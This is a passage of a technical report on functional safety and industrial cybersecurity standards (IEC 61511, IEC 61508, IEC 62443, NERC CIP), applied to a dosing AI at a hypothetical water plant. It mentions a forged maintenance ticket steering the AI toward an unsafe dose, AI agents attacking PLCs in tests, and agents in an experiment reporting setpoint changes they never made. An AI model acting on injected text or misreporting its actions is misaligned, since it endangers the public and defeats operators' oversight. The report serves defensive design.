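IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that owners may claim for equipment that does not meet its requirements. The 2003 edition required the claim for an ordinary control system to be below 10. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of a US committee on the standard, said in a 2025 podcast that the current edition allows up to 10. AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs*, a table from a LOPA handbook, shows that this limit is conservative. Published failure probabilities for ordinary control systems range from 0.1 down to 0.01, and the handbook uses 0.1.

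The same limit would apply to a gate on an ordinary industrial computer, so the water plant can claim at most a factor of ten for it. Marszal lists testing, documentation, protection from tampering and control of changes among the conditions the owner must meet to make that claim.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text also limits how reliable owners may assume the control system to be when its own failure causes the demand. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. According to Kenexis, the current edition still has a limit in the same clause. The water plant's starting figure of one demand in ten years is therefore close to the best the standard allows. An owner could not argue that the control system, with an AI now choosing its setpoints, will cause a dangerous overdose only once a century.

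Another rule limits how many protective layers running on the control system the owner can count in one accident scenario. The owner may count one if the control system caused the problem and two if something else did. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. If the flow stops because a control loop failed, the owner can count either an alarm that prompts the operator or an automatic cut to a minimum flame, but not both. If it stops because a pump broke down, the owner can count both.

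At the water plant, a bad setpoint that the AI writes through the control system is probably best treated as a control-system failure. The owner could then claim risk reduction from either the gate or the operator's response to a high-pH alarm on the SCADA screen, but not both. Putting the gate on separate hardware might avoid this limit, but the gate would still read the current setpoint from the PLC, so the owner would have to show that a PLC fault could not make the gate give a wrong result.

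Many control systems have a "hot standby" controller, but it takes over only when the main controller detects a fault in itself, so it does not protect against undetected faults. The current standard does not accept the two controllers as independent. Marszal advises that two layers in one control system share nothing except the central processor. He finds that two such layers, with separate sensors, input cards and outputs, can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but no arrangement of them reaches 1,000.

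### Requirements that the numbers leave out

A PFD of 0.0044 is not enough to make the pH trip a SIL 2 function. The formula covers parts that wear out or break at random, but many safety systems fail because somebody made a mistake, such as a wrong trip limit, a programming error or a bypass that a technician forgot to remove. Engineers call these systematic faults.

For example, if the SIS's own probe is ten minutes downstream of the pump, like the plant's other pH probe, the trip acts too late for the water already in the pipe, even if every part works perfectly. The designers need to move the probe or have the trip also divert the water. This is why IEC 61511 requires a written specification that defines the safe state, the trip limit and the response time for each function.

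Engineers can estimate the rates of random failures from records, but they cannot do this for design mistakes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, many systematic causes of failure can be judged only qualitatively. The standards therefore regulate how people work, requiring competent staff, independent reviews, controlled changes and records of every failure. IEC 61508 also grades many design techniques from "mandatory" to "not recommended", and becomes stricter as the SIL rises.

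IEC 61508 also sets requirements for architecture, based on hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults that a part of the function can have and still work. Lundteigen describes these requirements as a check on overconfident PFD calculations, since anyone can get a good PFD by assuming a low failure rate (λ). The fault tolerance required depends on how well engineers understand the device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are harmless or that its own diagnostics catch. A pH transmitter with a built-in processor usually counts as a complex device. If its safe failure fraction is 85%, one transmitter supports only SIL 1, two support SIL 2 and three support SIL 3.

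An alternative route allows a single device at SIL 2 when demands are rare, but only with extensive field data. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to collect. Lundteigen warns that a software upgrade can make such data invalid. An AI model that its supplier replaces every few months would never qualify for this route.

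The standards also require independence between the trip and the equipment that can cause the demand. IEC 61511 discourages using one probe for both control and safety if its failure would both raise the dose and disable the trip. Separate probes are only partly independent, because the same scale or slime can coat both. IEC 61511 also requires a manual stop that does not depend on the safety system's logic, unless the specification says otherwise.

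### Voting between channels

A trip can also fail by stopping the pump when nothing is wrong. At the water plant, the longer a false trip keeps the pump off, the greater the risk of corrosion. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept.

With several channels, engineers can choose how many must agree before the pump stops. "One out of two" (1oo2) stops it if either channel detects high pH. The trip misses an overdose only if both channels have failed, but either can cause a false trip. "Two out of two" (2oo2) stops the pump only if both channels detect high pH, which nearly eliminates false trips but makes a missed trip about twice as likely as with a single channel. "Two out of three" (2oo3) still works correctly if one channel misses high pH or falsely reports it.

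The table applies this to complete copies of the pH trip. If channels fail independently and technicians test them all at the same time, the PFD is (λT)²/3 for 1oo2, λT for 2oo2 and (λT)² for 2oo3. The other columns assume, for illustration, that 10% of failures affect all channels together, that each channel causes a false trip once in ten years, and that technicians fix false signals within a day.

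| Voting | PFD, independent failures | PFD, 10% shared failures | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | One in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | One in about 5 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0088 | 0.0083 | One in about 100 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | One in about 100 years |

If the two channels failed independently, the 1oo2 trip's PFD would be about 170 times lower than a single channel's. With 10% shared failures, it is less than ten times lower, and almost all of the remaining PFD comes from those shared failures. Adding a third or fourth identical probe would hardly change that, but adding a different kind of instrument might. A conductivity meter, for example, also responds to caustic but fails for different reasons.

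Without any credit for the gate, a 1oo2 trip would bring the water plant just within its limit at one demand a year. A 2oo3 trip is almost exactly at the limit and would need slightly more frequent tests, but it gives far fewer false trips, so it is probably the better choice for a plant that can't easily stop dosing. Either way, the owner has to meet the SIL 3 requirements for architecture and working methods, which makes a tenfold credit for a gate look attractive by comparison.

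### Whether an AI model can carry a SIL

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software part mentions AI only briefly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the rule as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neutral at SIL 1. The standard's entry covers only AI that corrects faults, and developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they can justify it.

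Khlaaf (2023) raises a stronger objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The standards control systematic faults by controlling how people specify, write and review software. Developers of a machine-learning model design how it learns, but what it learns comes from the data, so they can follow every recommended technique and still not know how the model will behave. A reviewer also cannot trace a requirement such as "never overdose" to particular lines of code in a neural network.

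ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, is the fullest official treatment of AI in functional safety so far. It describes methods but does not set requirements, and it sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report. The water-plant examples here are illustrative.

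| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions inside the safety system | A model decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making decisions | A model flags a drifting probe in the SIS |
| B1 and B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | A model drafts the trip's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The dosing AI |
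| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A model writes purchase orders for caustic |

The dosing AI fits Level C closely, because the report's example of that level is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Even if it isn't part of the safety system, the owner's analysis still needs to cover the AI's effect on the demand rate.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, and Class II with those standards plus extra methods. The report found no adequate methods for Class III at Levels A to C. Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II or III. The report allows only models that finish learning before deployment at Levels A to C, so a dosing AI that keeps learning from the plant would not qualify.

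The alternative is to contain the AI. The report describes a supervision function, built without AI, that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, and it mentions control barrier functions for processes that respond slowly. It warns that very tight limits can cancel the benefit of using AI. Containment could in principle move the dosing AI to Level D, but not while the AI still causes a demand every year.

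ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The scope of the first part includes non-AI safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it on 11 April 2026.

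A third edition of IEC 61508 is also close. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and its listings gave 13 November as the closing date for votes on several other parts. *Standards Development*, from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements on shared failures, which matter for any gate that uses the plant's own sensors. The software part will have an annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase means software that engineers configure with data, so the annex may not cover machine learning.

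### Whether the gate can carry one

The gate is more likely than the AI to meet a SIL because it is a short program with fixed rules. Engineers could develop it under IEC 61508 and then claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten. They would first have to define its safety function, for example "refuse any setpoint that would take the caustic concentration above twice normal". Everything that could defeat this function would have to meet the same SIL, including the flow meter, the clock and the software that loads the rules. Checking signatures and reading network messages takes a lot of code, so designers would do better to put the concentration check in a small separate controller.

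Even a gate with a SIL can't stop an overdose that has already started, so the trip is still necessary. For most waterworks, spending the money on a second channel for the trip would probably do more good than certifying a gate.

### Why an attacker breaks the formula

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that the trip's failures and the overdoses at the water plant happen independently. An attacker can disable the trip and then raise the dose, in which case the PFD no longer matters. If such an attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year, it alone would cause 0.001 harmful overdoses a year, twice the limit. Better probes and more frequent tests would barely reduce that risk. Nobody has the data to estimate the actual chance, and it could rise suddenly if somebody published a method of attack.

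Redundancy also protects less against attacks than against accidental failures. Three identical channels rarely fail by accident in the same week, but the same malicious code works on all three. The risk reduction credited to a gate can also nearly disappear under attack. Xia's simulated gate reduced risk about a hundredfold under normal conditions, but only by a factor of 1.05 under attack.

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports the findings of the security company FireEye. The attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers, which were Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. They then used malware now known as Triton to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a mismatch between the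 code in their redundant processors and shut the process down safely.

The shutdown exposed the attack. According to Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018), two safety systems had stopped the process after an apparent mistake by the attackers, and investigators found no tool for causing physical damage. The attackers' intended next step is therefore uncertain. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, says they wanted to disable the safety systems so that physical damage became possible, which is the most likely reason to reprogram a safety controller.

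Triton is good evidence for fail-safe design, since the controllers stopped the plant when their processors disagreed. It does little to show that redundancy keeps attackers out, because the comparison would have found no difference if the attackers had loaded matching code into every processor. This shutdown would count as a false trip in the calculations above, because the process itself was not in danger.

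In January 2018, Schneider announced that a previously unknown flaw in its controller's firmware had helped the attackers take control, as CyberCureME's *Schneider Electric* reports. A month earlier, Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) had stated that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider's finding is more reliable because its engineers had examined their own firmware. By Cisco's count, more than 15,000 sites used the system, though the malware reportedly hit only one. A hidden flaw like the one in the firmware is a systematic fault, which λ does not include.

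Triconex controllers have a physical key switch with a "program mode". As one defence, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key, lock it away and show an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode. The water plant should do the same if its SIS has such a switch. It should also keep the laptop that programs the SIS separate from the ones that program the gate and the PLC. Otherwise, one infected laptop could disable all three layers, even if the LOPA table lists them as independent.

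### Why a SIL does not convert into a security level

IEC 62443 has its own scale from 1 to 4, the security level (SL), which describes the skill and resources of the attacker that a zone or system should withstand. A SIL instead limits how often a function may fail, and no formula converts one into the other. SIL 2 and SL 2 are therefore not equivalent, though the matching numbers make them easy to confuse.

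The two scales can rank equipment in opposite orders. A simple relay trip with no network connection might achieve only SIL 1, but a remote attacker cannot reach it. A networked controller suitable for SIL 3 breaks down far less often, but an intruder may be able to reprogram it, as at the plant that Triton hit.

Improving the security of a safety system can create more safety work. A software update that closes a security hole changes the system, so engineers have to check the changed software again before they rely on it. If they delay the update until the next planned shutdown, the hole stays open for months.

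The standards call for engineers to coordinate the two analyses. According to Lundteigen, IEC 61511 requires a search for security weaknesses in the SIS. IEC's draft of the new IEC 61508 refers readers to IEC TR 63069, a separate report on combining safety and security. BSI, the British standards body, says TS 22440 includes general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of an AI system. The water plant's specification therefore needs separate entries for the pH trip's SIL and the SL of the zone that contains its controller.

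## What IEC 62443 demands at the boundary

The security level for the zone around the pH trip comes from a procedure in IEC 62443, a series of standards that IEC publishes jointly with the automation society ISA. Three of its parts matter most at the IT/OT boundary. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment, Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole control systems, and Part 4-2 sets requirements for products such as firewalls and PLCs.

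### From a drawing of the plant to a list of requirements

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), which is Part 3-2, gives the plant's owner five tasks:

1. Define the system under consideration.
2. Divide it into zones and conduits.
3. Assess the risk for each zone and conduit.
4. Set a target security level for each.
5. Document the security requirements.

IEC 62443 defines an industrial control system to include any hardware, software, people and policies that help run the process and can affect its safe and reliable operation. A dosing AI that requests setpoints is therefore part of that system, even if its server is in the office.

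A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is the set of communication channels between zones. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024) explains that every asset has to belong to a zone. The owner therefore has to assign the AI's server to one. The water plant could have five zones.

| Zone | Contents | Reason for a separate zone |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Email, tickets, purchasing | Receives messages from anyone |
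| AI | The program that signs and sends the AI's requests | Reads office text, yet can ask for a new setpoint |
| Buffer | Copy of the historian, relay for signed commands | Keeps the two sides from connecting directly |
| Control | Gateway, SCADA, PLC, pH probe | Runs the pump |
| Safety | SIS logic, its own probe, pump cut-off | Has to work even if an intruder controls the PLC |

The security level (SL) describes the attacker. SL 1 covers people who get around the zone boundary casually or by accident. SL 2 covers deliberate attempts with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control. SL 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

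These descriptions assume that skill and motivation rise together, which AI makes less likely. The AI agents' attacks on PLCs in Zhou and colleagues' tests suggest that an intruder with generic skills and little motivation may now be able to get from AI some of the expertise that marks SL 3. Those tests did not include getting through a boundary. An owner who chose SL 2 because no expert would bother to attack a small waterworks should therefore reconsider.

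The owner can set a separate security level for each of IEC 62443's seven foundational requirements: identification and authentication control, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. Levels run from 1 to 4, with 0 for no requirement. The conduit that carries the AI's commands might need level 3 for restricted data flow but only level 1 for data confidentiality, because an attacker gains little from reading one requested pump rate.

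### Target, capability and achieved levels

The target level (SL-T) is the level the risk assessment calls for. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product or system can provide when configured properly, and the achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installed plant actually has.

Most of the clauses in Parts 3-3 and 4-2 require only a capability, so the owner of a certified product still has to put that capability to use. In IEC 62443's terms, the owners of the Polish controllers whose signature check was off had bought a capability but never achieved the security it could provide.

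A plant can also achieve a higher security level than one of its components can provide. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which is Part 3-3, lets designers make up for a weak component with a "compensating countermeasure" elsewhere, provided they document it. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018) gives the example of a PLC with inadequate access control that its supplier sells with a firewall. The water plant's gateway can likewise compensate for an old PLC that can't verify a signature.

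### Deny by default, island mode and fail close

The requirement closest to fail-closed design is zone boundary protection (SR 5.2 in Part 3-3), which Part 4-2 applies to network devices as NDR 5.2. From SL 1, the device must be able to monitor and control traffic at the boundary. Three enhancements apply at higher levels.

| Enhancement | Applies from | What the device must be able to do | At the water plant |
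|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | SL 2 | Block all traffic that no rule allows | A forgotten office computer can't reach the PLC |
| Island mode | SL 3 | Block all communication through the boundary | Staff cut the plant off while attackers are in the office network |
| Fail close | SL 3 | Block all communication when the boundary protection itself fails | The gateway loses power and nothing gets through |

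SL 1 and SL 2 thus do not require fail close. A plant with a target of SL 2 could install a firewall that connects its two ports when it loses power and still meet this requirement, as long as it denies unknown traffic while working. An owner who wants the boundary to fail closed has to set a target of SL 3 for restricted data flow or write the feature into the purchase contract.

Even at SL 3, fail close covers less than the gate's rule for commands. ISA's wording applies it to "an operational failure of the boundary protection mechanisms", such as a hardware fault or a power failure. The water plant's gate is working normally when it refuses a request because the pH reading is 25 minutes old. A firewall with fail close would let the same request through, because the sender, address and protocol are all correct.

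Fail close also has a much broader effect. The gate blocks one command and stays open for the next, whereas fail close stops traffic in both directions, including the readings the AI needs. Fail close is the right response to a gateway failure, but it is a poor way to handle a failed pH probe.

### Predetermined outputs

SR 3.6, "deterministic output", concerns the equipment behind the boundary. ISA applies it from SL 1 to any component connected to the process. If an attack or fault keeps the component from operating normally, the component must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state. The guidance gives four options: remove power from the output, hold the last good value, go to a fixed value, or pick one of these according to the current state of the process.

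These largely match the fallbacks already considered for the caustic pump. During an attack, however, the "last good value" may be one the intruder set, for example by raising the rate to 30 before crashing the PLC.

SR 3.6 applies only when a component can't maintain normal operation as its supplier defines it. By most definitions, a PLC that has stopped receiving setpoints from an AI on the office network is still operating normally, so engineers have to program a fallback for that case themselves, with a watchdog timer or a similar device.

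### Essential functions limit "fail close"

Security measures can also stop a plant. The introduction to Part 3-3 states that they "should not have the potential to cause loss of essential services and functions", and IEC notes that office security measures often have that potential.

An essential function is one the plant needs to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep its equipment available. ISA gives three main examples: the safety function, the control function, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), a white paper from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), restates the binding rule in Part 3-3 that security measures in systems that need high availability must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it.

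The owner can check fail close against this rule by asking what would happen to each of the plant's functions if the boundary shut.

| Function | Essential? | If the boundary closes |
|---|---|---|
| The SIS stops the pump at high pH | Yes | Carries on |
| The PLC doses caustic | Yes | Carries on with its fallback |
| The operator watches and adjusts the pump through SCADA | Yes | Carries on, if the login server is inside the control zone |
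| The AI adjusts the setpoint | No, if the fallback works | Stops |
| The historian sends readings to the office | Usually not | Stops, and can catch up later |
| A remote operator runs the site at night | Yes, if nobody is there | Stops, unless there is another route |

Fail close is compatible with the rule only if every essential function can run without crossing the boundary. A staffed waterworks can meet this condition, though it may first have to move its login server inside the boundary. An unstaffed wind farm often can't, because the grid operator monitors and controls it across that boundary. The owner then needs a separate conduit for the grid operator, or a risk assessment that justifies temporarily losing remote control. ISA notes that substations must be able to operate in complete isolation, which keeps their protection working but doesn't help a grid operator who needs a wind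 farm to reduce its output.

The rule also restricts what the PLC may do when the boundary closes. ISAGCA warns that a loss of network communication can trigger a plant's fail-safe response. If the PLC treats a lost link as a fault and stops the pump, a power cut at the gateway interrupts the control function, and the town's water slowly turns corrosive. The owner should therefore decide in advance when the PLC should stop the pump, for example by letting it keep dosing by flow as long as its own readings agree.

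Authentication has a similar limit. ISA advises that identity checks should not hamper fast emergency actions at the site. For example, an operator who has to stop the pump shouldn't have to wait for a password server.

The exception for a risk assessment gives the owner wide discretion. If a process could poison a town within minutes, stopping it whenever the boundary fails may be the safest choice, and a good assessment would support that. But an owner could also use a careless assessment to justify a shutdown rule that nobody had thought through. An owner who decides before the boundary fails has more time to compare the hazards of running and stopping than the staff at Colonial had.

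### What a valid command may still do

Most requirements in IEC 62443 concern who is connected, what they may do and whether anybody has altered the data. The asset owner is largely responsible for judging whether a command makes sense.

SR 3.5, on input validation, comes closest. Components must check the syntax, length and content of inputs that affect the process, and the guidance mentions setpoints. But the guidance excludes legitimate whole numbers outside the expected range, which it treats as human error rather than a security matter. It also lists out-of-range values for a field among the things that good validation catches, so suppliers can reasonably disagree on whether a pump rate of 300 must fail validation. A rate of 28 on a quiet night would certainly pass, although it would add far too much caustic.

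SR 3.5 also calls for screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, so that it doesn't mistake content for commands. This fits language models surprisingly well, although ISA had in mind attacks on databases, where a program can recognise the characters that turn data into an instruction. A forged maintenance ticket has no such characters, so the owner can't achieve the clause's aim by filtering and has to limit what the model may do after reading the ticket.

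Part 4-2 requires components at SL 4 to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process, and gives a change to a critical setpoint as an example. The dosing AI makes too many proposals for two people to check each one, so it would be better to require dual approval for changes to the envelope, which are rare and matter more. An AI's own proposal should not count as one of the two approvals, since the purpose is to have two people who could each notice a mistake. ISA advises against dual approval for emergency shutdowns, where the delay could do more harm than the mistake.

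### An agent is a software process, and so a user

Part 3-3 dates from 2013 and the ISA edition of Part 4-2 from 2018, before companies had AI agents to connect, but their definitions still cover agents reasonably well. Users in IEC 62443 can be "humans, software processes or devices". An agent is a software process, while the server that runs it is a device, a physical asset with a separate entry in the inventory. Like every software process with access to the plant, the agent is also a user, with its own identity and permissions.

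This matters most when the agent logs in with an operator's account. The agent then has all the operator's permissions, and the log names the operator, who may not have been present. If the agent acts on a contractor's request, the gate needs both the agent's identity and the contractor's. Part 4-2 allows an application running on a person's behalf to include that person's identity when it authenticates itself.

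The requirements for software users are noticeably weaker than those for people at the lower levels.

| What components must be able to do | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate themselves to other components | Not required | Yes | With a unique identity | With a unique identity |
| Verify that a message is authentic | Only that nobody altered it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit software users to what their task requires | Basic permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
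| Prove who took an action | People only | People only | People only | Any user, including software |

At SL 2, two programs could share one identity, which would make it hard for the gate to distinguish the dosing AI from a reporting tool. Components must record the source of each logged event at every level, but only SL 4 requires evidence strong enough to settle a dispute over whether a program did something. Agents in Joo and Kim's experiment reported setpoint changes they had never made, so a plant has good reason to adopt that requirement for its AI even if it targets a lower level.

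The agent needs its own zone on the business side, with a single conduit through the buffer network to the gate. From SL 1 upwards, network devices at the boundary must be able to keep email and other general-purpose personal messages out of the control system. If an agent that needs office email or free-text tickets were placed in the control zone, it would bring in the same kind of material by another route. The agent also shouldn't share a zone with ordinary office computers, because an intruder on any of them would then be in the same zone as a program that can request more caustic.

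Another drawback of placing the language model inside the control zone is that its commands would no longer cross the boundary, so a gate there could not check them. But a small model that reads only sensors, such as ENEOS's distillation algorithm, can reasonably run beside the equipment, with the PLC enforcing its limits. If a supplier hosts the language model in the cloud, the model is outside any zone the plant controls. The zone then contains the owner's program that turns the model's output into signed requests, and that program should treat the output as untrusted.

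Certification helps less with the model than with the program around it. An agent that interfaces with the control system falls under "software application" in Part 4-2, and its supplier has to follow the secure development process in Part 4-1. An auditor can check how developers wrote and tested the code that holds the credentials, but the certificate would not show that the model chooses good doses. Similarly, integrity checks can detect a changed file on the plant's server but not a model that a supplier has replaced in the cloud.

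### ISA's suppliers draw a line at generative AI

ISA has so far issued positions and advice on AI, but no new clauses. In April 2025, suppliers convened by ISA and its alliance, including ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, produced the briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* to support research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The briefing is not an official ISA position.

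The group proposed a "bright line" under which generative AI should not have autonomous control of high-consequence systems, but may advise if a human "command broker" decides on each action. Deterministic machine learning, which always gives the same output for the same input, may do more than advise. The group's stated reason is that a language model can respond differently to the same situation.

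Determinism is a weak criterion for setting the boundary. A repeatable program can still give the same overdose every time, and the briefing describes machine learning that adjusts as it runs, which would also change its answers. A stronger argument is that nobody can test a large model completely. The briefing gives a precedent from the 1990s, when engineers replacing analogue circuits in nuclear plants found that the new software was too large to verify formally. For some systems with extremely severe consequences, engineers later wrapped the unverifiable device in a small logic device that they could test in full.

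That is essentially a gate, or the decision module in a Simplex design. It suggests a middle course that the bright line leaves out, in which an AI could act without a person approving each step if a small, testable device confined it to harmless values. This is probably safer for the caustic pump than relying on a command broker who approves 32 proposals a shift. The suppliers' line makes more sense when nobody can define the harmless values in advance, such as when reconfiguring a regional grid after a storm.

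### Zones and zero trust

Under the zone model, equipment tends to accept any command from inside its own network, a weakness that the attackers in Ukraine used in 2015. Zero trust, a strategy that the Forrester analyst John Kindervag introduced in 2010, requires the system to verify each request, wherever on the network it comes from, and to grant only the access that the request needs.

Some security engineers see zero trust as a replacement for zones, and others see it as a new name for segmentation and least privilege. Control's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025), a trade magazine article, argues that zero trust and zones are compatible because a zone can shrink until it contains one device. ISAGCA reaches the same conclusion by matching zero trust's "protect surface" to a zone and a network flow to a conduit. ISAGCA exists to promote IEC 62443, so it had a strong interest in reaching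 that conclusion. Neither text reports a test in a working plant.

Zero trust and IEC 62443 conflict over what should happen when verification fails. Suppose the water plant checks every request, including those from the operator's console, with a central identity server. If that server crashes, strict zero trust refuses the operator as well as the AI. Each additional check can also fail closed, and the rule on essential functions forbids most of those refusals. ISAGCA concedes that continuous verification may not be feasible in OT and would not introduce any security control whose failure takes away the operator's view or control of the process.

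The plant can set different authentication rules for different senders. The AI, remote suppliers and anyone else outside the control zone must prove their identity on every request, and the gateway refuses the request if it can't verify them. The operator's console keeps working on local credentials. Between the gateway and the PLC, ISAGCA suggests authenticating messages without encrypting them, which reduces the load on a slow controller and lets monitoring tools read the traffic.

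Zero trust would have helped on the private network that attackers used to reach the Polish heat plant. It would do much less if an AI that controls dosing read a forged ticket, because the AI would then make the wrong request with a genuine identity and valid permission.

### When the series is binding

IEC 62443 is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it, and a contract is the simpler route. The water company can require a gateway with SL 3 capability for restricted data flow, and can make the final payment depend on a test in which somebody disconnects the gateway's power and tries to send a command. Unlike a certificate, this tests the achieved level.

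CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft European amendment to IEC 62443-4-2, aligns the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If the European Commission accepts the result as a harmonised standard, suppliers who follow it can presume that they meet the parts of the Act it covers, though they may still comply another way. The table of contents in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) lists changes to the clauses on input validation and deterministic output, so anyone buying equipment for a gate should check the final wording.

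Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. It allows but does not require suppliers to achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and a dosing AI may qualify because its malfunction could injure people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal definition of an agent, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so owners should plan by the date in the latest consolidated text.

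## What NERC CIP demands of grid operators

Unlike IEC 62443, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) are mandatory for the companies that run the North American power grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has certified NERC as the one organisation that writes reliability standards. Once FERC approves a standard, either NERC or FERC can enforce it (FERC, 2026, Order No. 919). Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

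### Who has to comply, and for which computers

As of June 2025, about 1,673 US organisations had to follow CIP. Most of them own or operate power plants or transmission lines, or balance supply and demand. Some distribution companies must also comply, for example those whose automatic systems can cut off 300 MW of customer load to protect the wider grid. CIP does not cover waterworks, so the examples here come from a grid control centre.

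NERC and its six regional bodies audit these companies, which have to keep evidence of compliance for three years. Proving compliance is harder with AI, because the supplier often holds most of the evidence about a model.

The NERC CIP rules cover computers that could quickly harm the Bulk Electric System (BES), which is roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants. A device is a BES Cyber Asset if its loss or misuse would affect the reliable operation of that system within 15 minutes of when the device is needed or does the wrong thing. Having a backup doesn't exempt a device, because the definition disregards redundancy.

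Utilities group these assets into BES Cyber Systems and rate each system as high, medium or low impact. High-impact systems are mainly those at the largest control centres. Medium-impact systems include those at 500-kilovolt substations and those that could affect 1,500 MW or more at a single power plant. The rest are low impact and are subject to far fewer rules.

The 15-minute test covers an attack that opens breakers but not harm that develops slowly. It usually excludes a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand, even though a bad forecast can leave the grid short of power the next day. If the test applied to the water plant, it would exclude an AI that added too little caustic, because pipes take much longer than 15 minutes to corrode.

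Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that most of the OT behind generation and transmission now falls outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems, and that the share those rules cover is still shrinking. Many newer wind, solar and battery sites are too small for those rules to apply. NERC worries about a coordinated attack on many of these sites, like the one in Poland.

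### The perimeter and its rule of refusal

CIP-005 is the NERC CIP standard closest to fail-closed design. Its new version, *Cyber Security — Electronic Security Perimeter(s)*, requires an Electronic Security Perimeter (ESP) around every high- or medium-impact system that uses a routable protocol, which can carry messages from one network to another. If such a system is reachable from outside, the utility must permit only the communication it needs, document the reason, and deny everything else. Failing to deny the rest is a violation of the highest of four severity grades.

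CIP-005 uses the same deny-by-default principle that IEC 62443 applies from SL 2. It has no separate requirement for how a firewall must behave when it fails. A firewall that connected its ports directly to each other after a power cut would pass traffic without a documented reason, so an auditor could probably treat it as a violation, but the utility doesn't have to test for this beforehand.

Earlier versions of the standard required systems to be inside a network perimeter. The new version requires only that an electronic security perimeter (ESP) protect them. NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024), the technical rationale for the change, explains that this allows zero trust but still lets utilities keep their ordinary firewalls.

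Another new rule restricts who can access the administration pages of the equipment that creates the perimeter. This closes the kind of gap that let the attackers in Poland reach the heat plant.

People who connect from outside must go through an Intermediate System, a separate computer between them and the control system. They need multi-factor authentication to enter it, and the utility must protect the connection up to that point, usually with encryption. Because outsiders can reach the Intermediate System's login page, NERC assumes that an attacker may take it over. It therefore must not share a processor or memory with the control system, and its traffic must still pass through the Electronic Security Perimeter (ESP). The utility must also know when a supplier is connected and be able to cut the connection, whether a person or a program is using it.

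### Why protective relays are an exception

The requirement to deny unneeded traffic does not apply to "time sensitive communications of Protection Systems". During a short circuit, a protection relay may have to signal the relay at the other end of the line to open its breaker too. The breaker may need to trip within a few cycles of the alternating current. At 60 cycles a second, three cycles last 50 milliseconds, and a firewall that inspects each message could use up too much of that time.

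Utilities may omit access controls only where those controls would stop protection equipment from working in time. NERC considered how much delay each kind of traffic can tolerate. SCADA systems typically poll their equipment no more than once every two seconds, so they can tolerate the delay a firewall adds and get no exception.

The earlier rule for refusing doubtful commands leads to the same conclusion. A false trip usually disconnects one line, which the grid can normally survive, while a missed trip can destroy a transformer or let the fault spread. If a missed trip does nine times as much damage as a false one, the utility should block a trip message only when it is more than 90% likely to be harmful, and no firewall can reach that confidence in a few milliseconds.

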